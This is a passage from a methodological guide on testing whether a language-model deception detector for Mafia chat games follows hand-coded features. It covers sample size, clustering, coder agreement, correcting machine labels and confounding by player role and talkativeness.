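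With eight speakers, the check reliably detects only correlations of about 0.85 or stronger. If the true correlation were 0.5, a game of this size would produce a significant result a little under a quarter of the time.

The formula is for planning a study, and it takes a correlation that would matter if it existed. Putting in the observed −0.52 and reporting the answer as the power of the Mafia study would be a mistake. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, call power calculated after the fact uninformative because it adds nothing to the *p*-value.

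To estimate how large the true correlation might be, a researcher can look to the social sciences, where large studies and meta-analyses suggest treating correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 as relatively large (Rousselet, 2025, *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions*). One study of 884 people compared brain scans with personality traits and found no correlation above 0.27.

A model's scores could follow a feature more closely than that, because the scores here depend only on the chat and the model, while people's behaviour has many causes. The invented model that added 0.05 per message had a correlation of exactly 1 with message counts, and a handful of players would be enough to notice it. So a small check can catch a model that relies almost entirely on the counted feature. P1 and P3 already show that GPT-2 is not such a model, so any correlation between its scores and a feature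 would be weaker and need dozens of players to detect.

Detecting a correlation is also easier than estimating its size. If 85 players gave an *r* of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.48, too wide to tell whether accusing is closely related to the scores or barely related at all. Rousselet simulated samples from a population with no correlation. It took at least 69 observations for 90% of the estimates to fall within 0.2 of zero, and at least 110 for 70% to fall within 0.1.

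### Players who share a game

All these numbers are calculated as if players were independent, but players in the same game are not. One heated argument can make everyone accuse more. GPT-2's message scores also depend on the preceding chat, so the same conversation can raise or lower several players' predictions together. A second player from the same game therefore adds less information than a player from a new game.

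The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike members of a group are. It is 0 if players in the same game are no more alike than players from different games, and 1 if they are identical. For groups of *m* members, the design effect is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

and a study needs that many times more people than it would if they were independent. In an example from Naqvi and colleagues, classes of 20 students with an ICC of only 0.05 give a design effect of 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many students.

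The 44 Mafia games had 349 players who spoke, or about eight per game. Nobody has published an ICC for them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that ICCs vary very widely but are mostly between 0.00 and 0.20 in practice, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. To detect a true correlation of 0.3, researchers would need 85 × 1.7, or about 145 speakers, from about 18 games. The number of games depends heavily on the guessed ICC. It would be about 11 at an ICC of 0 and 26 at an ICC of 0.2.

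Dividing the number of speakers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. At an ICC of 0.1, the eight speakers in one game provide about as much information as 4.7 independent players.

The formula is an approximation here, because statisticians derived it for averages. In a correlation, each player contributes a product of two deviations, like those in the last column of the table of speakers. The relevant ICC is for those products, and it could be smaller or larger than the ICC for accusations alone.

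Grouping can matter far more than in this example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at tests of language models that ask several questions about the same passage. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

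Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the data. This works well with hundreds of passages. Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on small samples of simulated scores whose true average they knew, and the intervals contained that average less often than they should. Resampling the data, another popular method, also did badly. Among the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals that contained the true average at about the stated rate.

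The simulations concern average scores rather than correlations, but eighteen games is a small number of groups for either. A model that lets both the level of the scores and the effect of accusing vary between games would be better than a standard formula.

None of these methods can make up for having only one game, because estimating how much games differ takes at least two, and in practice many more. The interval from −0.90 to +0.29 describes the uncertainty about players like these eight, but doesn't account for the possibility that this game was unusual.

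Labelling the other four validation games would help. The five games together have 39 speakers, equivalent to about 23 independent speakers at an ICC of 0.1, which is enough to detect a true correlation of about 0.55. Any further games would have to come from GPT-2's training set. To get fair predictions for those games, the researchers could retrain the model several times, leaving out different games each time.

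### Choosing among features after looking

A researcher who tests more features is more likely to find one that fits by chance. With a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one significant correlation is 19% for four independent, irrelevant features and 64% for twenty.

When a researcher compares many behaviours with the scores of only a few players, chance alone can produce a strong correlation. If the researcher counts twenty behaviours for eight players, and none of them is related to the scores, the strongest of the twenty correlations will typically be about 0.74, positive or negative. That is as strong as the −0.73 for all ten Mafia players. Having more players reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rousselet generated 20 unrelated samples of 30 random values each and calculated all the correlations among them, and the strongest was −0.51.

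The classic demonstration is a 2009 brain-scan study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Some spots in its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a version of BERT that had random weights and had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised each layer's activity as a set of numbers, and correlated each number with whether the review was positive. Many of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, though the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

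The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With four features, the threshold is 0.0125, and a correlation among eight players must reach about 0.82 to pass. With twenty features, the correlation must reach about 0.90. These requirements are so high that the correction mainly shows that eight players are too few for a search across features.

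The Mafia study avoids the worst version of this problem. Ibraheem and colleagues took their four features from sentences that GPT-2 generated, set the weights using other games, and combined the features into one measure before comparing it with the predictions, rather than picking the best of four correlations. However, they do not report how many other features they considered or how they chose which validation game to label.

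Even with one measure, an analyst still has to decide whether to include the silent players and whether to correlate the raw values or the ranks.

| | Raw values | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All ten players | −0.73 | −0.80 |
| Eight who spoke | −0.52 | −0.65 |

There is a good reason to leave out the silent players, but using either raw values or ranks could be justified. Someone who had already seen the four numbers could easily argue for whichever gave the larger number. Writing down the features, exclusions and method before anyone compares the counts with the predictions removes that temptation.

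### Why small studies exaggerate

Small samples produce the most extreme estimates of correlation, so Rousselet describes it as a fallacy to assume that a correlation must be very strong because it shows up in a tiny sample.

With eight players, a correlation has to reach 0.71 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant result will overstate its size by at least three quarters. Researchers who publish only significant results will therefore publish only overestimates, even if their calculations are correct. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* shows that when the true correlation is 0.45 and there are about 20 observations or fewer, estimates at or below the true value have practically no chance of reaching significance. Occasionally, a significant correlation even has the wrong sign. When Rousselet simulated a true correlation of +0.4,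 0.77% of the samples gave a significant negative one.

Research on lying seems to have suffered from this. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke examined published data on cues to deception, the behaviours that are supposed to distinguish liars from honest people. Most researchers in the field agree that such cues are weak, but some studies have reported unusually large effects, and some researchers have recommended those cues for practical use. Luke used simulations to show that low statistical power, few estimates per cue and selective publication of positive results may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

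A set of cues can also predict well at first and then fail on new people. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that a combination of facial expressions, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe" predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, ten Brinke later tested whether these cues would pick out deceptive appeals and potential murderers in new cases, and they did not. Tentative language is similar to the Mafia study's "expressing confusion", which is based on about ten mafiosi.

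Ibraheem and colleagues ran no significance test on their table, so they did not select the result for significance. They may still have been more likely to include the table because it showed a visible pattern. Naqvi and colleagues suggest treating published effects as upper bounds when planning a new study, so anyone who wants to repeat the Mafia check should plan for a correlation well below 0.52, let alone 0.73.

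### What a small sample is good for

One labelled game can still refute claims that allow no exceptions. P1 and P3 alone show that the four counts do not determine GPT-2's prediction. P6 named nobody but scored slightly higher than P7, who made an accusation, so naming more players does not always mean a higher score. One mafioso who expressed confusion would disprove the rule that mafiosi never do, although even ten who expressed none would not be enough to prove it.

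A game like this can also suggest what to test next. P1's high score is hard to explain if GPT-2 responds mainly to accusations, and comparing P1's messages with P3's might reveal a fifth feature. The researcher would have to test that feature on a different game, because they chose it to fit the players in this one.

Small samples are also useful for planning. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilot studies to learn how much measurements vary and how many participants drop out, but advise against using them to estimate the size of an effect. In Mafia, a silent player is the equivalent of a dropout, and about one player in six never spoke. The six labelled games also show which behaviours are common enough to study. At the rates in the training games, one game would contain one or two requests for suggestions, while 18 games would contain about 14 from each role, just enough to start comparing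 the roles.

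## Labelling more games: agreement, error and machine annotators

Labelling 18 Mafia games instead of one means reading about 900 messages, and a research team would normally divide that work. If two members define an accusation differently, the correlation with the model's scores will depend partly on who labelled which game. Careful hand-coding therefore starts with a codebook, a document that defines each feature and gives rules for doubtful cases.

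### Deciding what counts as an accusation

In one of the games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected, a player called Julie wrote "I bet it's Mandy. Mandy is an evil name" six seconds after the first greeting. Julie was probably joking, since nobody had done anything suspicious yet. But even a joke can start a vote against someone, and Mandy answered "C'mon guy" and "I'm nice".

A codebook could count every message that names a player as a possible mafioso, or it could leave out jokes. Coders will probably agree more often under the broader rule, because they don't have to judge whether a message is serious. But if the researchers are testing whether the model responds to serious suspicion, the broader rule is a worse measure, because it also counts jokes.

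Short definitions leave some cases unclear. *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines an accusation as a claim that someone "has a specific identity or strategic behavior". Julie's message fits this definition. Taken literally, the definition also covers "I think Dev is a villager", which most players would call a defence.

The team also has to choose a unit to label. Julie's message names Mandy twice, which makes two accusations if coders count mentions and one if they count messages. Ibraheem and colleagues counted messages, so a player who spreads one thought over three short messages can add three to the count. Rating each player as a whole is quicker, but the team can't break those ratings down later, while it can easily add up message labels by player or by game.

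Coders need to see some of the conversation that came before each message they label, since "I think so too" is an accusation only if it follows one. When Lai and colleagues trained models to recognise persuasion strategies, including the previous five utterances in the input improved the results.

Coders should not know the players' roles or see the model's scores. Roles are hard to hide in Mafia, because a coder who reads a transcript in order will learn some of them from the announcements after each elimination. Kao and colleagues removed these announcements before giving transcripts to their detector, and transcripts for human coders need the same edit. Later messages can still reveal a role ("told you it was Dev"), so it also helps to show coders the messages in random order, each with only a few preceding lines.

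Finally, at least two people should independently code some of the same messages. Ibraheem and colleagues do not report how many people coded their six games, how well they agreed or whether they knew the roles. Knowing the roles could have affected the coding of the five training games in particular, because the weights in *D* come from the differences between the roles' counts.

### Cohen's kappa

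Suppose that coders A and B each read the same 100 messages and mark the accusations.

| | B: accusation | B: no accusation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accusation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: no accusation | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages, but two people who marked messages at random would also agree often, because most messages are not accusations. If A marks 20% and B marks 25%, they will both mark a message 5% of the time by chance (0.20 × 0.25) and both leave it unmarked 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 65%.

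Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieve. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If B had marked nothing, the two coders would have agreed on 80 messages, with a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works for more than two coders.

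The 15 disagreements show which rules the codebook lacks. After adding those rules, the coders should test themselves on new messages, since they have already discussed the old ones.

Kappa measures agreement on individual messages, but the correlation check uses a count for each player. If coder A marks one of Dev's messages and coder B marks a different one, they disagree on two messages but both give Dev a count of 1. A team should therefore also report how closely the two coders' player counts match.

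### Two larger collections of coded games

Lai and colleagues' collection is the closest fit for a Mafia check. It has 199 transcripts of filmed games, mostly One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with 26,647 utterances. Three annotators marked six persuasion strategies, including accusation, defence and "interrogation" (questions about someone's identity or behaviour). They found 3,499 accusations, or about 18 per game. Annotator agreement on accusation (alpha) was 0.74 for videos from the Ego4D research collection and 0.67 for YouTube videos.

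To train the three annotators, the researchers had them all code the same dialogues, discussed the disagreements and agreed on a general rule for them. They repeated this until alpha exceeded 0.6 for every strategy, and then the annotators coded the remaining dialogues independently. The published alphas come from the last training round. They may slightly overstate agreement, because training stopped the first time every alpha passed 0.6, which is more likely to happen on an easy batch.

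Some characters in One Night Ultimate Werewolf swap players' cards, so a player can become a werewolf without knowing it. The final role is then a poor guide to who was trying to deceive the others. Anyone testing a role detector on these games would need to allow for this difference in the rules.

Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, labelled over 10,000 messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. They first split the messages into sentences and paid five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge each of 16,000 sentences. They accepted a label only if pairs of workers agreed at least 75% of the time and the workers' estimated accuracy exceeded 0.65. Only one of the four labels, "reasoning", met both conditions.

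The researchers then simplified the instructions and split a label that had combined the sender's and the recipient's moves. They trained five people with master's degrees in linguistics, who relabelled 6,000 sentences. The estimated accuracies rose to between 0.65 and 0.74, and the researchers accepted all four of the new labels, although pairs of annotators agreed only 73% or 74% of the time on two of them.

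Raw agreement can also be misleading. The linguists agreed 90% of the time on whether a sentence discussed another player's move, compared with 73% for the recipient's move. But only about 10% of sentences discussed another player's move, so annotators who marked that share at random would agree 83% of the time. The recipient's move came up in 45% of sentences, which puts chance agreement at 51%. Correcting for chance gives kappas of about 0.40 for another player's move and 0.46 for the recipient's. These figures are rough because the published shares describe the combined labels rather than each annotator's own. Even so, most or all of the 17-point gap in raw agreement arises because few sentences discuss another player's move.

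The Diplomacy labels would not help much in checking a lie detector. None of them covers accusations, and Jaidka and colleagues kept only sentences that the sender had marked as truthful, so there are no lies to compare the truthful sentences with.

### How coding errors change a correlation

Even trained coders make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, each player's count is the true count plus an error that has nothing to do with the model's score. Such errors don't make the counts rise or fall with the scores, but they do make the counts more spread out. That increases the bottom of the fraction in the formula for *r* and leaves the top the same on average, so the correlation shrinks:

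$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in the counts that comes from real differences between players. At a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.50 × √0.6, or 0.39. (The general formula also includes the reliability of the other variable. Here that variable is the model's score, which is free of error because the question is about the score itself.)

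If two coders make independent errors, the correlation between their player counts estimates the reliability of one coder. Averaging their counts cancels some of the errors. If each coder has a reliability of 0.6, the average has a reliability of 0.75, which would raise the observed correlation from 0.39 to 0.43.

Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the counts' reliability. This adds no information about the players. If the counts in the labelled Mafia game had a reliability of 0.6, the correction would change the correlation for the eight speakers from −0.52 to −0.67. It would also widen the confidence interval, moving its lower end from −0.90 to −1.16, which is impossible for a correlation.

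Random errors therefore increase the number of games a team needs. With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.23, and detecting it would take about 30 games instead of 18. There may not be that many usable games. Kao and colleagues kept only 28 of the 44 that Ibraheem and colleagues collected, because in the other 16 the players did not vote or had technical problems. By their count, the 28 games average 72.5 messages each, compared with 49 across all 44 in the original paper, so the dropped games probably contained very few messages.

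Non-random errors are more dangerous because they can create a false correlation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling errors follow patterns that come from human judgement and effort, and criticises the common habit of treating them as random noise. For example, a coder who knows the players' roles might label an ambiguous remark as an accusation when a mafioso makes it and as small talk when a bystander does.

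The five invented players from earlier have scores from 0.10 to 0.50. If each of them actually made two accusations, accusing cannot explain why their scores differ. But if the coder credits the two mafiosi, Dev and Eva, with one extra accusation each, the counts become 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and their correlation with the scores is 0.87. The model ranks Dev and Eva highest because they sent the most messages, while the coder gives them higher counts because the coder knows they are mafiosi. A second coder who also knew the roles might make the same mistakes, and kappa would then be high.

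### Language models as coders

A language model can follow the same codebook and label all 2,162 Mafia messages in minutes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews studies showing that language models can match or outperform crowdworkers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. It also describes their systematic preference for longer and more detailed options. If a labelling model were also more inclined to label long messages as accusations, its labels would correlate with the scores of any detector that responds to length.

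Checking one language model with another is a weak safeguard. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that different models often make highly correlated errors, so two of them can agree closely and both be wrong.

Even a labelling model with high accuracy can create a false difference between groups. Suppose we have 1,000 messages from mafiosi and 1,000 from bystanders, with 200 real accusations in each group. The model finds every accusation by the mafiosi but wrongly adds 100 more, and it misses 100 of the accusations by bystanders. It labels 90% of the messages in each group correctly, yet it counts three times as many accusations by mafiosi as by bystanders (300 against 100).

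Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that labels that are over 90% accurate can still badly distort a result if the errors are related to the variables under study. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated labels with 90% accuracy, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

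Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, looked at how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions about real texts. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 social science labelling tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Whether mafiosi accuse more than bystanders is a question of the same form. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one from human labels.

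The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time, averaged over two kinds of mistake. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, 26% of the tests using GPT-4o's labels found one. Where the human labels did show a difference, 36% of the tests missed or reversed it.

These mistakes occurred even when the labels were accurate or human coders agreed well. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Across tasks, agreement between human coders did not predict how often machine labels would mislead. A high kappa between two people therefore does not justify having a language model label the rest without checking its labels.

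Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model and prompt, intended or not. It is very easy to do on purpose, since at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before they see any correlation and by reporting every combination they tried.

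The 31% probably overstates the risk for a team working today. GPT-4o was among the best models in the study, and the error rate fell as models became more capable, though with diminishing returns. The definition of a wrong conclusion is also strict, since a *p* of 0.04 from one set of labels and 0.06 from the other counts as one. The false positive rate was highest, at close to 70%, when the human labels only just missed significance, but errors were also frequent far from the threshold.

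### Correcting machine labels with a hand-coded sample

If people label a random sample of the same messages, researchers can estimate how wrong the machine labels are and subtract the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, and its simplest case is estimating an average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

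Here *f* is the machine label (1 for an accusation, 0 otherwise) and *Y* is the human label. The first average covers the *N* messages with only a machine label. The second covers the *n* messages with both labels and measures how much the machine overcounts.

Suppose a team wants to know what share of the 2,162 Mafia messages are accusations, and people label a random sample of 200. The machine marks 60 of these as accusations and the people mark 44, with 40 marked by both. The machine therefore has 20 false alarms and 4 misses, so it overcounts by 16/200, or 8 percentage points. If it marks 31% of the other 1,962 messages, the corrected estimate is 31% − 8% = 23%.

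The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the machine's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_{f}$ the variance of its labels. In the example these are 0.114 and 0.214, which gives 23% ± 5.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 22% ± 5.7 points. All those machine labels have improved the precision about as much as 50 more human labels would have.

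The gain depends heavily on the machine's accuracy. With 6 false alarms and 2 misses instead of 20 and 4, the margin would fall to about 3.3 points, the same as nearly 600 human labels would give. If the machine labelled only 80% of the messages correctly, the interval would be wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) removes this disadvantage with a parameter λ, chosen from the data, that multiplies the machine labels in both averages. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary estimate from human labels.

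The formula treats messages as independent, but many come from the same game, so the real margins would be wider. The hand-labelled messages must also be a random sample of all the messages. If a team labels the games that look most interesting, it would measure the machine's error on those games, which might differ from its error on the others.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, corrects each label before the analysis. A statistical model predicts the human label from the machine label and other information about the message. If $\hat{g}$ is that prediction, the corrected label is

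$$\tilde{Y} = \hat{g} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat{g})$$

where *R* is 1 if a person labelled the message and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the researchers chose it for hand-labelling.

Ten messages might each have a prediction of 0.7 although none is an accusation. With π = 0.1, a person will label about one of the ten. The other nine keep the value 0.7, for a total of 6.3. The hand-labelled one gets 0.7 + 10 × (0 − 0.7) = −6.3, so the ten add up to 0, the true number of accusations. A value of −6.3 is impossible for a single message, but the totals are right on average, however bad the predictions are. Researchers can hand-label doubtful messages more often than clear ones, provided they know every message's probability of selection and it is never zero.

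Egami and colleagues developed the method for regressions in which the labels are the outcome. Researchers can meet this condition in a correlation check by treating "is this message an accusation?" as the outcome and the player's score as the explanatory variable. They should report the slope of that regression rather than calculate *r* from the corrected labels, because the corrected labels vary more than real ones and the extra variation would shrink *r*, just as random coding errors do.

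Software for both methods is free. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists the Python package ppi_py for the first and the R package dsl for the second, which can also correct a label that serves as the explanatory variable. The labelling model's probabilities are worth saving along with its yes-or-no answers, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the choice between them can affect the precision of the corrected result.

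Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods of this kind greatly reduced false positives, but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

Machine labels would hardly be worth the trouble for the Mafia games, because one person could read all 2,162 messages in about 18 hours at half a minute each. Machine labels become more attractive for larger collections, like the 26,647 Werewolf utterances.

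### When the human labels are also uncertain

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the second to the more realistic case where ordinary coders make mistakes and an expert reviews only some of their work. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the machine's.

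In their simulations, two coders labelled about 10% of 50,000 items, and the expert reviewed between a tenth and a quarter of those. Adding the coders' labels to the machine labels and the expert's decisions reduced the typical error by 10–17%, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

Sending only disagreements to the expert, as many teams do, would not work here, because two coders can make the same mistake and the expert would never see it. Chew and Williams allow the expert to review disagreements more often, but some of the cases on which the coders agree must also have a known chance of selection.

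Egami and Shin's method needs no trusted human labels. It combines three or more imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models, and estimates each set's error rates from how the sets agree with one another. The method assumes that the labellers make independent errors given the true label and measurable properties of the text, such as its length or difficulty. This is a strong assumption for language models that share mistakes. Egami and Shin provide tests that can reveal some violations, and they regard their method as a complement to methods that use human labels.

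### What more labels cannot repair

Better labelling does not increase the number of players, so once a team has coded every message in the usable Mafia games, it needs new games to narrow the interval further. Games between AI players are easy to produce, and Kao and colleagues simulated 35 of them with GPT-4o. But the simulated players wrote about 110 words per message, compared with 6 for the human players, so a correlation from those games might not hold for human chat.

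The statistics also cannot determine what counts as an accusation. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that the expert's procedure would assign. If the codebook counts Julie's joke as an accusation, every correction will bring the estimate closer to a count that includes jokes. Two teams with different codebooks could both label perfectly and still find different correlations.

Even perfect labels for thousands of players would not remove confounding. If the original pattern among the five invented players held among 10,000, the researchers would get a very narrow confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80, even though the model does not use the feature.

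## Why a feature can follow the predictions without being used

A feature that the model does not use will still correlate with the scores if something else links the two. In Mafia, the link could be the player's role, how much the player talks, or another behaviour that often accompanies the one the researchers counted.

### When the role explains both

Suppose mafiosi accuse more than bystanders, and a model identifies mafiosi fairly well from their spelling alone. Players who accuse a lot will tend to be mafiosi, and the model will tend to give mafiosi high scores, so accusations will correlate with the scores.

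The size of this correlation follows from two others. Rescale the role *T*, the accusation count *F* and the score *S* so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *a* is the correlation between accusing and role, and *b* the correlation between score and role, then

$$F = aT + e, \qquad S = bT + u$$

where *e* and *u* are the parts that the role does not account for. The correlation between two rescaled quantities is the average of their product, written E[ ]:

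$$r_{FS} = E[FS] = ab\,E[T^2] + a\,E[Tu] + b\,E[Te] + E[eu]$$

E[*T*²] is 1, and the next two terms are 0 because *e* and *u* are uncorrelated with the role. If accusations and scores have nothing in common apart from the role, the last term is 0 too, and only *ab* remains. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the correlation between accusations and scores is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A team that labelled enough games would find this correlation highly significant, even though the model responds only to spelling.

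The problem gets worse as models improve. If *b* rises to 0.9, the correlation rises to 0.45. A perfect detector's scores would correlate with accusing exactly as strongly as the role does, whatever the detector responded to.

The remedy is to compare players who have the same role. The model sees only text, so the role can affect the score only through something in the text, such as spelling. Among bystanders alone, those who accuse a lot are no more likely than the others to spell like mafiosi, so this source of correlation disappears. The comparison works even if the researchers don't know that spelling was responsible.

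Testing only the bystanders moderately increases the number of games needed. Of the 349 players who spoke in the 44 Mafia games, 265 were bystanders, or about six per game. If players in the same game are as alike as assumed earlier (an intracluster correlation of 0.1), detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 21 games with bystanders alone, compared with 18 with all players. The mafiosi are worth checking separately, but only 84 of them spoke.

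The one labelled game resembles the example. Among its eight speakers, the correlation with being a mafioso is −0.50 for *D* and 0.58 for GPT-2's prediction. The role alone would therefore produce a correlation of about −0.29 between *D* and the predictions, more than half of the observed −0.52.

Among the six bystanders who spoke, the correlation is −0.60, so the pattern in this game does not depend on the difference between the roles. But with six players, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.95 to +0.41, and leaving out P0 weakens the correlation to −0.34. The two mafiosi show the opposite pattern, since P2 accused more than P1 and got a lower score.

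GPT-2's mistake about P0 is more useful here than its correct results for P1 and P2. P0 was a bystander but named other players often and got the highest score, so P0's role cannot explain why the naming and the score match. P0 may just have talked a lot, though.

### Talkative players do more of everything

Bystanders differ a lot in how much they talk, so comparing them with one another does not remove the effect of talkativeness. A player who sends more messages has more chances to accuse someone, express confusion or ask a question.

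In the five hand-labelled training games, mafiosi referred to other players about twice as often as bystanders did. Across all 44 games, mafiosi also sent about twice as many messages, averaging 8.9 each compared with 4.2 for bystanders. Dividing the feature averages by these message averages gives a rough rate per message.

| Feature | Per mafioso | Per bystander | Per message, mafiosi | Per message, bystanders |
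|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refers to players | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2. Confusion | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 3. Refers to players for elimination | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4. Asks who to eliminate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For the two features that dominate *D*, the difference between the roles disappears. Mafiosi may name other players more often just because they talk more. The other two features still differ between the roles, but the evidence for this comes from a handful of messages.

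This calculation is only suggestive, because the feature counts come from five games and the message averages come from 44 games. If the mafiosi in those five games sent only six messages each, their rate of referring to players would be 0.33, clearly above the bystanders' 0.25. Ibraheem and colleagues don't report message counts for the labelled games, but anyone with the transcripts could count them in a few minutes.

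Talkativeness also affects GPT-2's score. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a player's messages is the same as adding their logarithms to the log-odds that the player is a mafioso. About 24% of the players who spoke were mafiosi, so the log-odds can reasonably start at ln(0.24/0.76), or −1.15. Suppose that each message adds 0.3, which means GPT-2 rates it as 1.35 times as likely to come from a mafioso as from a bystander. After three messages the log-odds are −0.25 and the score is 0.44. After ten messages the score is 0.86, even though every message was equally suspicious.

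More messages raise the score only if the player's typical message points towards the mafia. If each message instead subtracted 0.3 from the log-odds, three messages would give a score of 0.11 and ten would give 0.02. In the labelled game, however, all eight speakers scored at least 0.40. If GPT-2 started from a probability near 0.24, even the bystanders' messages raised their scores, and talking more would tend to make anyone look guilty.

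BERT's utterance classification is less exposed to this problem, since it averages over a player's messages instead of adding them up.

The product rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. Suppose each message has a one in four chance of naming another player, regardless of who sends it. Speakers sent an average of 6.2 messages each, and a plausible guess for the standard deviation is 5. The number of references to other players would then correlate with the number of messages at about 0.76. If message counts correlate with the scores at 0.6, references will correlate with the scores at 0.76 × 0.6, or about 0.45, even if names have no effect on the model.

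In their 2020 abstract, Ibraheem and colleagues reported that mafiosi spoke more even though talkative players tended to be eliminated. Part of the reason may be that the mafia choose the victims at night, so bystanders lose speaking time. Ibraheem and colleagues also cite two studies from other settings in which deceivers used fewer words or sent shorter messages in online chat. In Hartwig and Bond's data, statement length barely correlates with lying (−.04). The amount of talk can therefore distort a correlation check in either direction, depending on where the texts come from.

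A similar problem arises in games between AI players. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 simulated games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate their crewmates. Copies of the language model Llama 3.2 played all the roles. Another model, Gemini, labelled their statements and classed 91% of the deceptive ones as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal answers. Across games, equivocation correlated at 0.57 with "directives", such as suggestions about where to go next. But 98% of all utterances were directives, so the correlation is weak evidence of a special link between suggestions and evasion. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that deception grows with the overall amount of communication.

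Equivocation also correlated at about 0.57 with the number of players voted out. Each surviving player got three turns to speak at every meeting, so games with more meetings contained more of almost every behaviour. A detector whose scores rose with game length would therefore seem to track equivocation.

Dividing both the accusation count and the evidence in the score by the number of messages does not reliably solve the problem, because the shared denominator can create a new correlation. GPT-2 allows a better comparison because it computes a likelihood ratio for every message. Researchers can compare the ratios for a player's accusing messages with those for the same player's other messages. The player's role and total number of messages are the same for both groups, so neither can explain a difference.

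### Behaviours that go together

A message that accuses someone has other properties too. It usually contains a name, for example, and a model might respond to names whether or not the message is an accusation.

Features 1 and 3 overlap by definition, and their counts correlate at 0.73 among the eight speakers in the labelled game. So if the model uses one of them, the other will also follow the predictions, even if the model doesn't use it.

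When two features overlap this much, separating their effects takes more data. The variance of an estimated regression weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the features. When *r* is 0.73, the factor is about 2.1, so researchers need roughly twice as many players to estimate either feature's weight as precisely as they could if the features were uncorrelated.

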